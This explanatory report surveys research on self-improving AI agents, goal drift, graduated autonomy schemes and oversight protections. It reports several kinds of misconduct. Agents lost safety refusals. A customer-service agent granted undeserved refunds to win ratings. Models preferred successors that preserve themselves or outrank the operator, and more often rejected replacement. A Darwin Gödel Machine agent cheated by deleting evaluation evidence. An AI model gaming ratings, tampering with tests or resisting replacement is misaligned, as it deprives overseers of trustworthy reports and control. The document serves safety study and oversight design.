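The agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did change. The paper tests agents that update their models, memories, tools or workflows for "misevolution", which is self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. These agents also ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

| What changed | How it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
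| Memory | A coding agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of software tasks | It refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4% |
| Workflow | A search over 20 iterations revised the steps a coding system follows | The system refused 5.6% of such requests, down from 36.3% |
| Tools | Agents made tools for harmless tasks and reused them in sensitive ones | On average, 65.5% of cases were unsafe |
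| Model | Models trained themselves on tasks that they had generated | All became less safe on standard tests |

Most of these results concern behaviour, which can change without a change in goals. In the workflow experiment, the underlying model did not change. The new workflow generated three answers and chose the best, which tended to be the most detailed. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. An agent that builds an insecure tool may have the right goal but know little about security. Even the coding agent's loss of caution need not reflect a new goal, because a prompt full of advice on completing tasks could make refusal less likely without changing the agent's overall goal.

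The customer-service experiment comes closer to goal drift. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of contact between users and an agent that remembered its past cases. The agent behaved safely until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it tended to give refunds to get good ratings. The change lasted, nobody had authorised it, and it came from the agent's own memory. The agent may have started to pursue ratings instead of good service, which would be a change of aim, or it may have concluded that refunds were good service.

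The researchers also gave seven models hand-written memories in which the most successful past action was wrong for the present case. In one example, a medical agent that had learned to reassure patients recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. On average, 71.8% of the responses were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no memory. Because people wrote the memories, this larger test shows how models use a misleading history, not how often agents would create one.

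### What models would put into a successor

An agent that designs its own successor could deliberately pass on its goals. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether this depends on what a model takes itself to be. They trained five open models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights, the running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. They trained a separate variant of each model on each definition, for a total of 25. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions.

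In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor and has to choose how to configure it. The successor can be a continuation of the model, an independent system that gives the model's instructions priority over the operator's, or an independent system that follows the operator. These are the average choices across the five models:

| What "I" refers to | Continuation of the model | Puts the model first | Follows the operator |
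|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The change was large only for models that identified with something a successor could share. A successor can belong to the same family or pursue the same goal, but it has new weights and runs as a new process. The training also affected how models responded to correction. After training, models that identified with their preferences were 24 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace them, and those that identified with their goal were 8 points more likely.

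In another scenario, models had to decide whether their successor would share their preferences or have different ones. Even the models without special training chose a successor that shared their preferences 98% of the time, which fits Omohundro's argument well. But they did not have the option of leaving the decision to the operator, and when they could choose a successor that followed the operator, the same models did so 96% of the time. They seem to have had a preference for continuity that was easily outweighed.

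The models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations. No model modified itself or built anything, and the researchers changed how the models described themselves. The experiment therefore measured stated preferences about preserving aims, not drift, with one round of training per variant. Hao and Ho conclude that people cannot assume by default that a model with one of these self-conceptions will build the successor it was told to build. For now, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that an apparently factual statement about a model's identity can affect its answers about whom its successor should obey.

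### Restoring the original instructions

One remedy is to store the agent's instructions where it cannot edit them and restore them regularly. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, did this with agents running Claude Opus 5 that repeatedly improved a program. Each agent's instructions included a short statement of values, such as caution or openness to change, and the system restored the original statement before each of 15 sessions.

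On a programming-contest problem, all ten runs with the openness values beat all ten with the cautious ones. In a variant where agents could revise their values, the performance gap narrowed, as agents with the best starting values got worse and those with the worst got better. These revisions were not goal drift, because the researchers had allowed them and the task stayed the same. But the result suggests that locking the original statement of values is most useful when people chose it well.

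Restoring the text may not restore the behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful, then changed it to decisive and brief. The agent built up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another model rated how strongly the decisive style showed in the agent's answers to five difficult business questions. The rating was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

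(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This was a small experiment with a single model family. The users' requests for speed might have produced the same memories and decisive style even under the original description. Either way, restoring one file was not enough, and a proper rollback would have to include the memory. The agent's aims may not have changed, since it could pursue the same goal with either brisk or careful advice.

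### Comparing the agent with its original version

Another remedy is to compare each new version with the first one. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index that combines changes in the meaning of a model's outputs (38% of the weight), their statistical distribution (29%), their structure (21%) and their vocabulary (12%). The improvement process stops if the index passes 0.44. The researchers set the weights using human judgements of drift on a small set of tasks.

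Despite its name, the index measures changes in output, which can occur without a change in aim, as when a model corrects a wrong answer. In tests with a small model, Qwen3-8B, the average index was well below the threshold, at 0.320 for programming tasks, where quality rose by 18.3%, and 0.354 for questions about truthfulness. But separate checks on the truthfulness questions found 170 rule violations, including 91 fabrications, so the index gave little warning of the most important problem. The paper also gives conflicting convergence rates of 27.5% and 91.5% of tasks, so its figures need some caution.

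A fixed set of tests can be more informative if it includes cases where the given aim conflicts with likely rival aims. For the customer-service agent, a useful test would offer a choice between granting an undeserved refund and getting a good rating, or correctly refusing it and getting a bad one. Testers would need to run this test on the whole agent, including its memory. The models in Shao and colleagues' experiment gave no unsafe responses without memory, so testing the model alone would have missed the problem.

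How often an agent is tested also matters. Shao and colleagues tested their customer-service agent every ten rounds and saw the change at round 60. If they had tested it only at rounds 50 and 100, the agent could have handed out refunds for at least 40 rounds before anyone noticed.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that a fixed evaluator can still distort which changes survive, because it may have been biased from the start. Comparing later versions of an agent with the original has the same problem. If the original learned the wrong goal in training, a successor that keeps that goal will pass the comparison.

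Finding drift is also easier than repairing it. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the tests with hand-written memories, a similar instruction reduced unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. Extra safety training raised the safety score of one self-trained model only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

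Finally, a comparison with the original will flag good changes as well as bad ones. If the company approves the agent's better definition of harm, the next version should fail the old tests about nurses' questions and fraud. Someone then has to update those tests but leave the emotional manipulation tests unchanged, since the company has approved no change there.

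## Graduated autonomy schemes and their rules for promotion

A company that has caught its agent drifting may still want to give it more freedom later, and it needs a way to decide when. Graduated autonomy schemes define levels that an agent can move up or down as evidence about it accumulates. The published schemes measure different things, so a "level 4" agent in one may have little in common with a "level 4" agent in another. Most designers describe the levels carefully but give no precise rule for moving an agent between them.

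### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their five levels after what the user does. To illustrate the levels, they describe how one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, would behave at each level when asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
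|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share the work, and the user can edit anything or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for guidance |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or wants to do something consequential |
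| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row, so its developers choose its level. The levels describe how an agent works on a task, but they don't specify whether it may modify itself. An agent that consults its user about every paragraph of a report could still rewrite its own prompts without asking.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, should issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would then run its own private tests.

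An autonomy case provides evidence of an agent's restraint but little evidence of its reliability. A level 3 certificate would usefully show that the agent consults its user. But because level 5 is the highest level, any agent, even one that is bad at its job, would meet the requirement for a level 5 certificate, taken literally. Allowing an agent to operate at level 5 would therefore need other support, and the researchers suggest combining autonomy cases with safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

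They also sketch a test that comes closer to justifying a promotion. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a required success rate, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. This is more informative than an ordinary benchmark score, but the result depends heavily on the required success rate. If that rate is 80%, an agent could fail a fifth of the time and still count as level 5.

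### Permission as distinct from capability

The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Zheng, Dong and colleagues avoid this in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) by using two ladders. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, which needed to extend its existing risk-review process for AI projects to agents.

One ladder, from C1 to C5, describes what an agent can do. C1 covers simple pattern recognition, and a C5 agent could run a whole operation. The other ladder, from A1 to A5, describes what the company allows. At A1, people do the work and use the agent for single tasks. At A2, the agent only gives advice. At A3, it acts under supervision, and people approve its actions or can reverse them. At A4, people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps. At A5, they set only policies.

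An agent's capability level caps its permission level, so a C3 agent can get at most A3. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the reviewers choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company uses, both one level below their cap. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair, which makes it C4, but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so it operates at A3. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

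These decisions seem sensible and show that a company can hold an agent below its technical limit in practice. Under the paper's framework, a company may move an agent from A2 to A3 as the company's confidence grows and its ability to reverse mistakes improves, or move the agent back if conditions change. But the framework does not specify how to measure that confidence or how much is enough.

### Who decides how the system improves

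Neither of these ladders directly addresses self-improvement, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that some organisations may want extra capability levels for it. *The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026) sorts systems into five levels by who decides how they improve. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) similarly measures autonomy by which decisions a system can revise without a person. These range from small operating choices, through tuning, up to the system's design. What the system is for, including what counts as a correct result, is a separate decision above all of these. On this view, an agent could choose all its methods while people still decide what counts as success.

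*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks robots that learn from physical experience on six levels. At L0, a robot makes no lasting change on its own. At L1 it improves at a single task by a fixed procedure, and at L2 it also improves the procedure. L3 and L4 match L1 and L2, except that the gains extend across several tasks. L5 requires an independent evaluator to show, under controlled conditions, that each update brings a larger gain than the one before. No surveyed system demonstrates recursive self-improvement by the paper's definition.

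This ladder measures what a robot has achieved, not what it should be free to do. A robot could reach L4 inside a locked laboratory where a person approves every experiment. Treating its level as permission to act freely would repeat the confusion that the ExxonMobil framework is designed to prevent.

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *ARYA*, put self-modification on the ladder itself. They are the chief executive and chief technology officer of ARYA Labs and are describing their own product, so theirs is a developer's proposal with a developer's claims attached. It has six levels:

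- A1: people carry out every action.
- A2: the system proposes actions, and people approve and carry them out.
- A3: the system carries out actions that a person has approved.
- A4: it acts alone and notifies a person.
- A5: it acts alone within set constraints.
- A6: it may also modify its own architecture, algorithms and parameters, with people as auditors.

Every self-modification must pass automatic code analysis, formal verification with Z3 (a program that checks logical formulas), authorisation by a separate "Safety Kernel", a trial run in a sandbox and a full regression test suite. The company reports that the whole sequence takes roughly 11 to 70 seconds. Z3 can check only properties that someone has written as formulas, so a proof that a change preserves them does not show that the new version is safe in other respects.

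It is also unclear which parts of the system stay fixed. Dobrin and Chmiel state that no component can alter or bypass the Safety Kernel, but they list safety validation among the processes that the system can improve. If that validation includes the tests that later changes must pass, the guarantee depends entirely on the part that the system cannot change.

ARYA has a partial promotion rule. The limits on self-improvement "expand with track record" and contract after incidents, but the paper does not specify how long the record must be or how serious an incident must be to trigger a contraction. The company's defence application runs at autonomy level A3, but the end user can change the level. The paper reports production use in three industries in one place and seven in another, so its account of deployment should be treated with some caution.

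Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models (2026) is looser still. It commits the company to giving Claude more autonomy as trust grows, but defines no levels of autonomy and no test of when trust has grown enough. This leaves Anthropic free to respond to new evidence, but outsiders cannot use the document to check whether a particular expansion was justified.

### The Digital Apprentice

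A single autonomy level for a whole agent can hide large differences between its tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine people who had built a small language model with the help of agents rated the agents' autonomy higher for running experiments, monitoring and deployment than for designing the architecture or the learning algorithms. These ratings are the developers' own impressions, but they suggest that an agent might earn more autonomy for some tasks than for others.

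*The Digital Apprentice*, a 2026 paper by Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, presents a scheme based on this idea and, unusually, gives an explicit rule for promotion. The agent in this scheme learns a professional's way of working, and each of its skills is always in one of four states.

| State | What the agent may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Watch people work and form hypotheses, without producing anything | Guides the agent's inferences |
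| L0, sandbox | Produce isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Produce outputs intended for real use | Approves each output before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill independently, with continuous monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

A skill moves from observation to the sandbox once a person authorises this after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on how often people have to correct the agent. The outputs for each skill are divided into windows of *N* consecutive outputs. With *c*(*x*) equal to 1 if output *x* needed a correction and 0 if it did not, the correction rate for a window *W* is

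ρ(*W*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*x*)

To promote a skill after window *t*, all of the following must hold:

- ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋₃), so the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ, where τ is the highest acceptable correction rate.
- If a validated automatic scorer is available, at least a set share of the outputs reach an acceptable score.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

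Suppose each window has *N* = 50 outputs and the limit τ on the correction rate is 5%. An agent that drafts contracts needs 12 corrections in its first window, then 8, 5 and 2. After the fourth window its correction rate is 4%, which is below the limit and well below the 24% rate three windows earlier. If the scorer also finds enough acceptable drafts, a person may promote the skill. The first promotion therefore takes at least 200 outputs. These values of *N* and τ are only examples, since Weber and Taneja fix the three-window gap but leave the other thresholds open.

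The system demotes a skill without a human decision if its correction rate exceeds a separate threshold, or if new requests are so unlike earlier ones that its uncertainty becomes too high. To be promoted again, the skill must meet all the conditions afresh and receive a new authorisation. Making demotion easier than promotion makes sense for most work, because an unnecessary demotion adds some reviewing time, while an agent that keeps its freedom after it has got worse can do real damage.

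The scheme also distinguishes three reasons why quality might appear to fall. If the professional has changed how they work, the agent needs more observation. If the agent has got worse, it needs a rollback and more frequent review. If the standard has changed, the earlier scores need recalculating before comparison with new ones. This matters for the promotion rule because a drop in corrections is weak evidence of improvement if reviewers have adopted a more lenient standard.

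### What the pilot tested

Weber and Taneja tested parts of their system on one collection of professional material, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. A Qwen model wrote the answers, and a Gemma model scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including whether they gave a clear next step and stayed within a safe scope. The average score was 0.717 with simple retrieval of relevant passages, and 0.957 after the system had turned the material into explicit guidance on method and style.

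The researchers then switched to requests on a new topic. The average score fell to 0.930, and the score for giving a clear next step fell more sharply, to 0.770. Combining answers from several different prompts raised the next-step score to 0.905 and brought the average back to 0.957.

This is modest evidence that the system can detect some kinds of decline and recover from them. The scores came from one language model, before human validation, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. More importantly, the pilot did not test promotion. No skill moved up or down a level, and the paper reports no correction rates, so the pilot gives no evidence that skills are reliable after promotion.

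### A rule that rewards improvement

The formula alone implies that an agent that never makes a mistake can never be promoted beyond the sandbox, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. It also implies that an agent with a steady error rate of 2% has only about a 35% chance of doing better in one window of 50 than it did three windows earlier, and that improvement would be luck.

The improvement condition is presumably meant to show that the agent is learning, but a company deciding whether to trust an agent should care more about how good it is now. Dropping this condition for skills whose correction rate has stayed low over several windows could fix the rule.

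The rule also counts every correction equally. A misspelt name and a deleted database each add one to the total, so a skill that fails badly once in a thousand uses could easily pass. A company could use Zheng and colleagues' review of risk and reversibility to set the highest level a skill may reach, and use the correction rate to decide when the skill gets there.

### When reviewers catch fewer errors

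The correction rate depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. For example, an agent's true error rate might stay at 12%. If reviewers catch every error at first but only a third once they get used to approving its work, the correction rate falls from 12% to 4%, making the agent appear to improve when it has not.

The last column below gives the chance that the agent meets both correction-rate conditions at a single check, assuming windows of 50, a 5% limit, and an earlier comparison window in which reviewers caught everything.

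| Share of errors caught now | Correction rate | Errors that get through | Chance of meeting both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 0% | 5% |
| Two-thirds | 8% | 4% | 22% |
| One-third | 4% | 8% | 66% |

The rule is most likely to promote the agent when people are checking it least carefully. Weber and Taneja recognise this weakness, citing research on automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a system that usually works. They say that an organisation must monitor its reviewers' engagement, but their promotion formula contains no term for engagement.

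The scorer and the required authorisation help only if they add independent information. A scorer that shares the agent's blind spots will approve the same bad outputs. The person who authorises the promotion may see only the falling correction rate, and may well be one of the reviewers whose attention has lapsed. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could exploit disengaged users and gradually persuade them to approve risky actions.

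Demotion has a similar problem. At L2, people no longer approve every output. If they check a tenth of an agent's outputs and the system counts the rest as needing no correction, a true error rate of 12% shows up as about 1.2%. A demotion threshold of 10% would then never take effect. The system could avoid this by calculating the rate only from outputs that somebody has checked.

### What fifty good outputs show

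Even perfect reviewers can't learn much from one window. If an agent has a true error rate of *e* and its errors are independent, its chance of producing *n* outputs without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 50 outputs, this chance is 5% when *e* is about 5.8%. A window of 50 outputs with no errors is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error in about one output in 17.

| Outputs without a recorded error | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers catch everything | If they catch a third |
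|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Whether 5.8% is good enough depends on the skill. It would probably be fine for first drafts of emails that someone will read anyway. At that rate, an agent that deletes old files without asking could delete a needed file every day.

Checking more windows makes it more likely that at least one will look good by luck. Among 40 skills that each have a true error rate of 5.8%, about two would have an error-free first window by chance. A skill with a 12% error rate has only a 5% chance of meeting the 5% limit in any one window, even with perfect reviewers, but over 20 windows it has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once. Whoever authorises a promotion should therefore look at the skill's whole record. A company could also replace the fixed limit with a betting test like the one in PACE,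 which remains valid however often someone checks it.

These calculations also assume that future outputs will resemble past ones. An agent promoted for its work on routine contracts might do much worse on a merger, and a larger sample of routine contracts would not reveal this.

### Seeded checks

Weber and Taneja recommend "periodic seeded checks" of the reviewers but give no details. Such checks usually involve mixing outputs with known errors into the ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Dividing the correction rate by the share of known errors they catch gives an estimate of the agent's true error rate.

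In the example above, suppose the company plants 30 errors and reviewers catch 10. Dividing the 4% correction rate by the one-third catch rate gives the true error rate of 12%, so the apparent improvement disappears. A promotion rule that used this adjusted rate would keep the agent at its current level of autonomy.

The estimate is imprecise because catching 10 of 30 errors is compatible with a true catch rate from about 17% to 53%. Even if the 4% is exact, the agent's error rate could be between roughly 8% and 23%. To know the catch rate to within ten percentage points, the company would have to plant about 85 errors. Spread over ten windows of 50, these would make up about one in seven of the outputs reviewers see, which could change how much attention they pay during the test.

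Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If reviewers catch 90% of planted spelling mistakes but only a third of the agent's subtle legal mistakes, the adjusted rate will be about 4.4%, and the company will wrongly conclude that its reviewers are alert. The best planted errors are probably the agent's own past errors that somebody found late, though even these can't represent mistakes that nobody has noticed. Seeded checks therefore deal fairly well with inattentive reviewers, but they help much less with attentive reviewers who share the agent's misconceptions.

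### Applying the rule to research

This rule suits only some of a research agent's skills. Reviewers can tell whether its code runs and whether a table matches the data, so the agent could earn autonomy in those skills within weeks. They would need far longer to judge its choice of research questions.

Promotion would also be slow. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days to produce a paper, so one agent would need 1,200 days to produce the four windows of 50 papers required for a first promotion. Running 200 agents at once would shorten this to six days, but somebody would have to review 200 papers, and at $3,000 per agent the total budget would be $600,000. Smaller windows would save time and money but provide weaker evidence. With ten papers and no recorded errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

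A company could instead promote the agent to make narrower decisions, such as choosing the next experiment within an agreed question. These decisions occur often enough to measure, and experts can judge many of them fairly quickly. The agent would gain freedom over methods first, while people kept control of questions and measures of success. This seems about right given the evidence that agents are better at choosing methods. But a hundred good choices of experiment would not show that the agent can choose a research programme, so they should not earn it the authority to do so.

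### Should an earned level lapse after self-modification?

An autonomy level that an agent earned before modifying itself may no longer be appropriate, because evidence about the earlier version may not apply to the new one.

In the scheme Feng and colleagues propose, an autonomy certificate applies to an agent with a particular specification and environment, so changing either one can invalidate it. For example, a new tool for editing databases would create new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer would then have to reapply with the updated agent and a new autonomy case, though the process could be faster for minor changes.

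The Digital Apprentice stores people's corrections in a memory that affects later outputs within hours, and may eventually use them to train the model. The system rejects a model update that lowers quality scores, but demotion depends on the correction rate and the uncertainty of the requests. A skill could therefore keep its autonomy level after an accepted update unless its performance later fell. The conditions for promotion encourage change, since an agent that never changed could meet the improvement condition only by luck or because reviewers became less careful.

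Both approaches are hard to apply to an agent that often modifies itself. If every change cancels all earned levels and each level takes 200 reviewed outputs to regain, an agent that accepts forty changes a month would need 8,000 reviews a month for a single skill. If levels never lapse, an agent could earn autonomy with one version and use it with a very different one. Under Zheng and colleagues' framework, self-modification could even raise the cap on an agent's permission by making the agent more capable, so reviewers would at least have to reassess both levels.

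A sensible promotion rule would depend on what changed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* distinguishes improvements within a single episode, lasting changes, and changes to the procedures that govern later updates. Together with the three levels of claim that Pu and colleagues distinguish, these categories suggest the following untested rule.

| What the agent changed | What should happen to its level |
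|---|---|
| Its approach to the current task only | Nothing |
| A prompt, memory or tool that it will keep using | Affected skills drop a level until they pass new tests, and other skills get a brief check |
| Its model's weights, or how it selects training data | Every skill that depends on the new model has to qualify again |
| The procedure that proposes and selects later changes | All levels lapse, and further self-modification stops until people have compared the old and new procedures |
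| The tests that decide which changes to keep | The change takes effect only if an outside evaluator approves it |

The last row follows the robot framework. Zhou and colleagues require an outside evaluator to judge any change to the system's internal tests, because a verifier that judges its own revisions could learn to satisfy its own standard without improving. They also require anyone who later extends the outside evaluation to either retest earlier versions or keep some test tasks unchanged throughout.

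The second row requires a brief check of skills that seem unaffected, because a change meant to improve one skill can affect other behavior. For example, Shao and colleagues' coding agent became more willing to help with harmful requests, which a retest of only its programming skills would have missed.

Someone also has to decide which row applies. If the agent classifies its own changes, it could keep its freedom by calling a major change minor, whether through bad judgement or because its aims have drifted. Comparing files automatically would be a safer way to detect lasting changes, but it doesn't always show how much a change matters. For example, one line in a prompt was enough to make the agents in Roesner and Kohno's experiment write insecure code.

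Retesting takes less work if the company separates development from use. The agent could modify itself freely in a sandbox, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did over 80 iterations, while the company deployed one chosen version each month. Only that version would need to requalify, so the forty changes would require 200 reviews for each skill instead of 8,000. The agent would improve more slowly in real use, because what it learned from daily corrections would have to wait for the next release. For skills where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, continuous updating may be worth the extra risk.

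### Can self-assessment alone earn more freedom?

None of these schemes lets an agent decide on its own that it has earned freedom over its methods. Weber and Taneja write that "the agent cannot promote itself." Feng and colleagues have an outside body decide on a certificate, and at ExxonMobil the company's risk reviewers set the level.

At level A6 of ARYA's scheme, the system proposes a change, predicts its effect with its own simulator and checks it with its own verification process, without a person approving each change. The Safety Kernel, which the company describes as a separate service that the system cannot alter, must still authorise the change. The scheme therefore relies on fixed automatic checks as well as the system's own assessment. It is hard to judge from the company's own description whether those checks are independent enough.

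The 48-hour gate in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is a more modest example, in which one AI agent could release others from a restriction on their method. This was not strictly self-assessment, but agents that share a model could easily make the same mistake about when the work is done.

Self-assessment also matters within a level. An agent at Feng and colleagues' level 4 must ask for approval before consequential actions, but it must often judge for itself which actions are consequential. If it wrongly decides that a change to its method is routine, it makes the change without asking. A company can reduce this risk by listing actions that always need approval, but no list will cover every case in open-ended research. So some of the agent's freedom will depend on its own judgement, even if people make every decision about promotion.

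## Oversight required at each level of autonomy

An agent can make many decisions alone if people can still see what it did, judge it by a standard it did not set, and undo it. The agent therefore must not be able to change its objective, the acceptance test, its permissions and budget, the record of changes, or the means of rollback, though it may suggest changes to any of them.

### What each protection does

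Preventing an agent from changing its objective protects against goal drift and against the agent replacing a hard problem with an easier one. If the update mechanism can rewrite the objective, later checks lose their value because they compare the agent with the new objective. For example, an agent that dropped emotional manipulation from its definition of harm would pass later harmlessness tests even if it manipulated people.

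The acceptance test stops useless or harmful changes from becoming permanent. The test data, the scoring code and any evidence the scorer reads need protecting, since one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated by removing that evidence. If an agent dropped the slowest 20 of a test's 200 security cases to save computing time, a later version could fail all 20 and still score 100%.

Permissions determine which files and systems an agent can reach, and the budget limits its computing, spending and number of attempts. Both limit the damage from a mistake that every other check missed. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside laboratories have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. If an agent can extend its own permissions, a small fault can affect far more files and systems.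 An agent that can raise its own budget can also appear to improve when it has not. If each attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success and a checker can pick out a successful one, going from one attempt to three raises the success rate from 30% to 66%.

The record of changes helps reviewers trace faults. Pu and colleagues hold that reviewers must be able to identify what changed and why the system accepted it. An agent that can edit the record might hide a bad change, or it might lose important details by summarising old logs to save space. OpenAI's guidelines for training, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend write-once storage. This protects existing entries but does not guarantee that the record is complete, so software outside the agent should write it.

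Rollback requires saved copies of earlier versions, a way to stop the current one, and someone authorised to stop it and restore an old one. If the update mechanism can change these, a new version might delete old copies to free up space, or store its memory in a format that earlier versions cannot read. People would probably discover either problem only when they needed to roll back, so it makes sense to practise restoring an old version beforehand.

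People can recover from a weakened test once they notice it, if the record is sound and the rollback works. But a rollback cannot recall leaked data, so permissions matter most for harms of that kind.

All five protections are necessary even when the agent has little freedom, but how much people have to do themselves depends on the agent's level of autonomy. No published standard sets this out for self-modification, but the following arrangement would fit the evidence so far.

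| What the agent may do to itself | What people do |
|---|---|
| Suggest changes | Make and test each change |
| Make changes that a person has approved | Read each proposal and its test results before it takes effect |
| Keep any change that passes a fixed test | Review samples, watch results in use, and pause or restore when necessary |
| Revise how it proposes and selects changes | Compare the old and new procedures, approve each revision, and retest later versions |

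An article in the National Law Review proposes a stricter rule, under which firms could require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Taken literally, this would rule out the third row, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's automatic loop. A firm could perhaps meet the rule's purpose by approving a whole sandboxed experiment, then separately approving any version that leaves the sandbox. The same article suggests naming a senior person who answers for the system, as financial firms must do for automated trading. That person would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding of it to know when.

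### One change from proposal to reversal

Pu and colleagues divide an improvement cycle into diagnosing a limitation, generating a revision, evaluating it and implementing it. A hypothetical example shows where people are involved.

A company's coding agent retrains its model every month on records of its past work, using only runs in which the finished code passed its tests. The agent finds that it works slowly and proposes training only on the fastest tenth of those runs. It writes down the expected benefit, the cost, and what result would count against the idea. A program outside the agent compares the files, sees that the change affects the selection of training data, and sends the proposal to a person.

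The company trains two copies of the same model, one under each rule, with the same amount of computing power, and gives both 1,000 tasks that the agent has never seen. Under the new rule, the average time per task falls from 10 minutes to 7. But the number of solutions missing a necessary security check rises from 20 to 50, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The fastest runs were often fast because the agent skipped the check.

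The reviewer sends the change back, although it would have passed an acceptance test that measured only speed. The agent then adds a condition that every selected run must include the check. In a second trial, the average time is 7.5 minutes and 22 solutions lack the check. The reviewer approves the new version for 5% of the company's work for two weeks. She also decides in advance that the system will automatically pause this version if more than 4% of at least 100 inspected solutions lack the check.

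After ten days, inspectors have looked at 300 solutions and found that 18 of them (6%) lack the check. The system pauses the new version. The company's internal tools turn out to use an older library, which the trial tasks did not cover.

Restoring the old model and the old selection rule is quick, but the company also needs to set aside the 2,000 runs that the paused version saved for next month's training. Perhaps 120 of them contain the fault. Because code without the security check still passes its ordinary tests, the old rule could select those runs, and the restored model could learn the fault from them. To find all 2,000, the company needs a record of which version produced each run. It also has to inspect any code that the paused version has already put into use.

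Reversal is probably the least tested part of this process. One survey that Pu and colleagues discuss found limited evidence of systems that successfully resumed adapting after repair.

### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a company policy that ties safeguards to what a model can do. It has two thresholds for AI self-improvement.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
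|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet a high standard |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research and development | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

A model can reach the Critical threshold by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks) and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator. After three months at that pace, the company would already have gone through about three generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

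The other sign should therefore give the warning, but it is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, objects that the framework gives no criterion for a superhuman research scientist, even though models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks. It also points out that in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. Decisions about safeguards are made and overseen entirely within OpenAI, whose work a halt would stop. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

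These thresholds also measure capability, not autonomy. A very capable model that only answered questions might reach both, and a weak agent would reach neither even if it could rewrite its own acceptance test.

OpenAI first applied a Critical designation in a different category, cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, and the company required stronger safeguards for its release. So in practice, OpenAI can release a model designated Critical once it judges the safeguards adequate.

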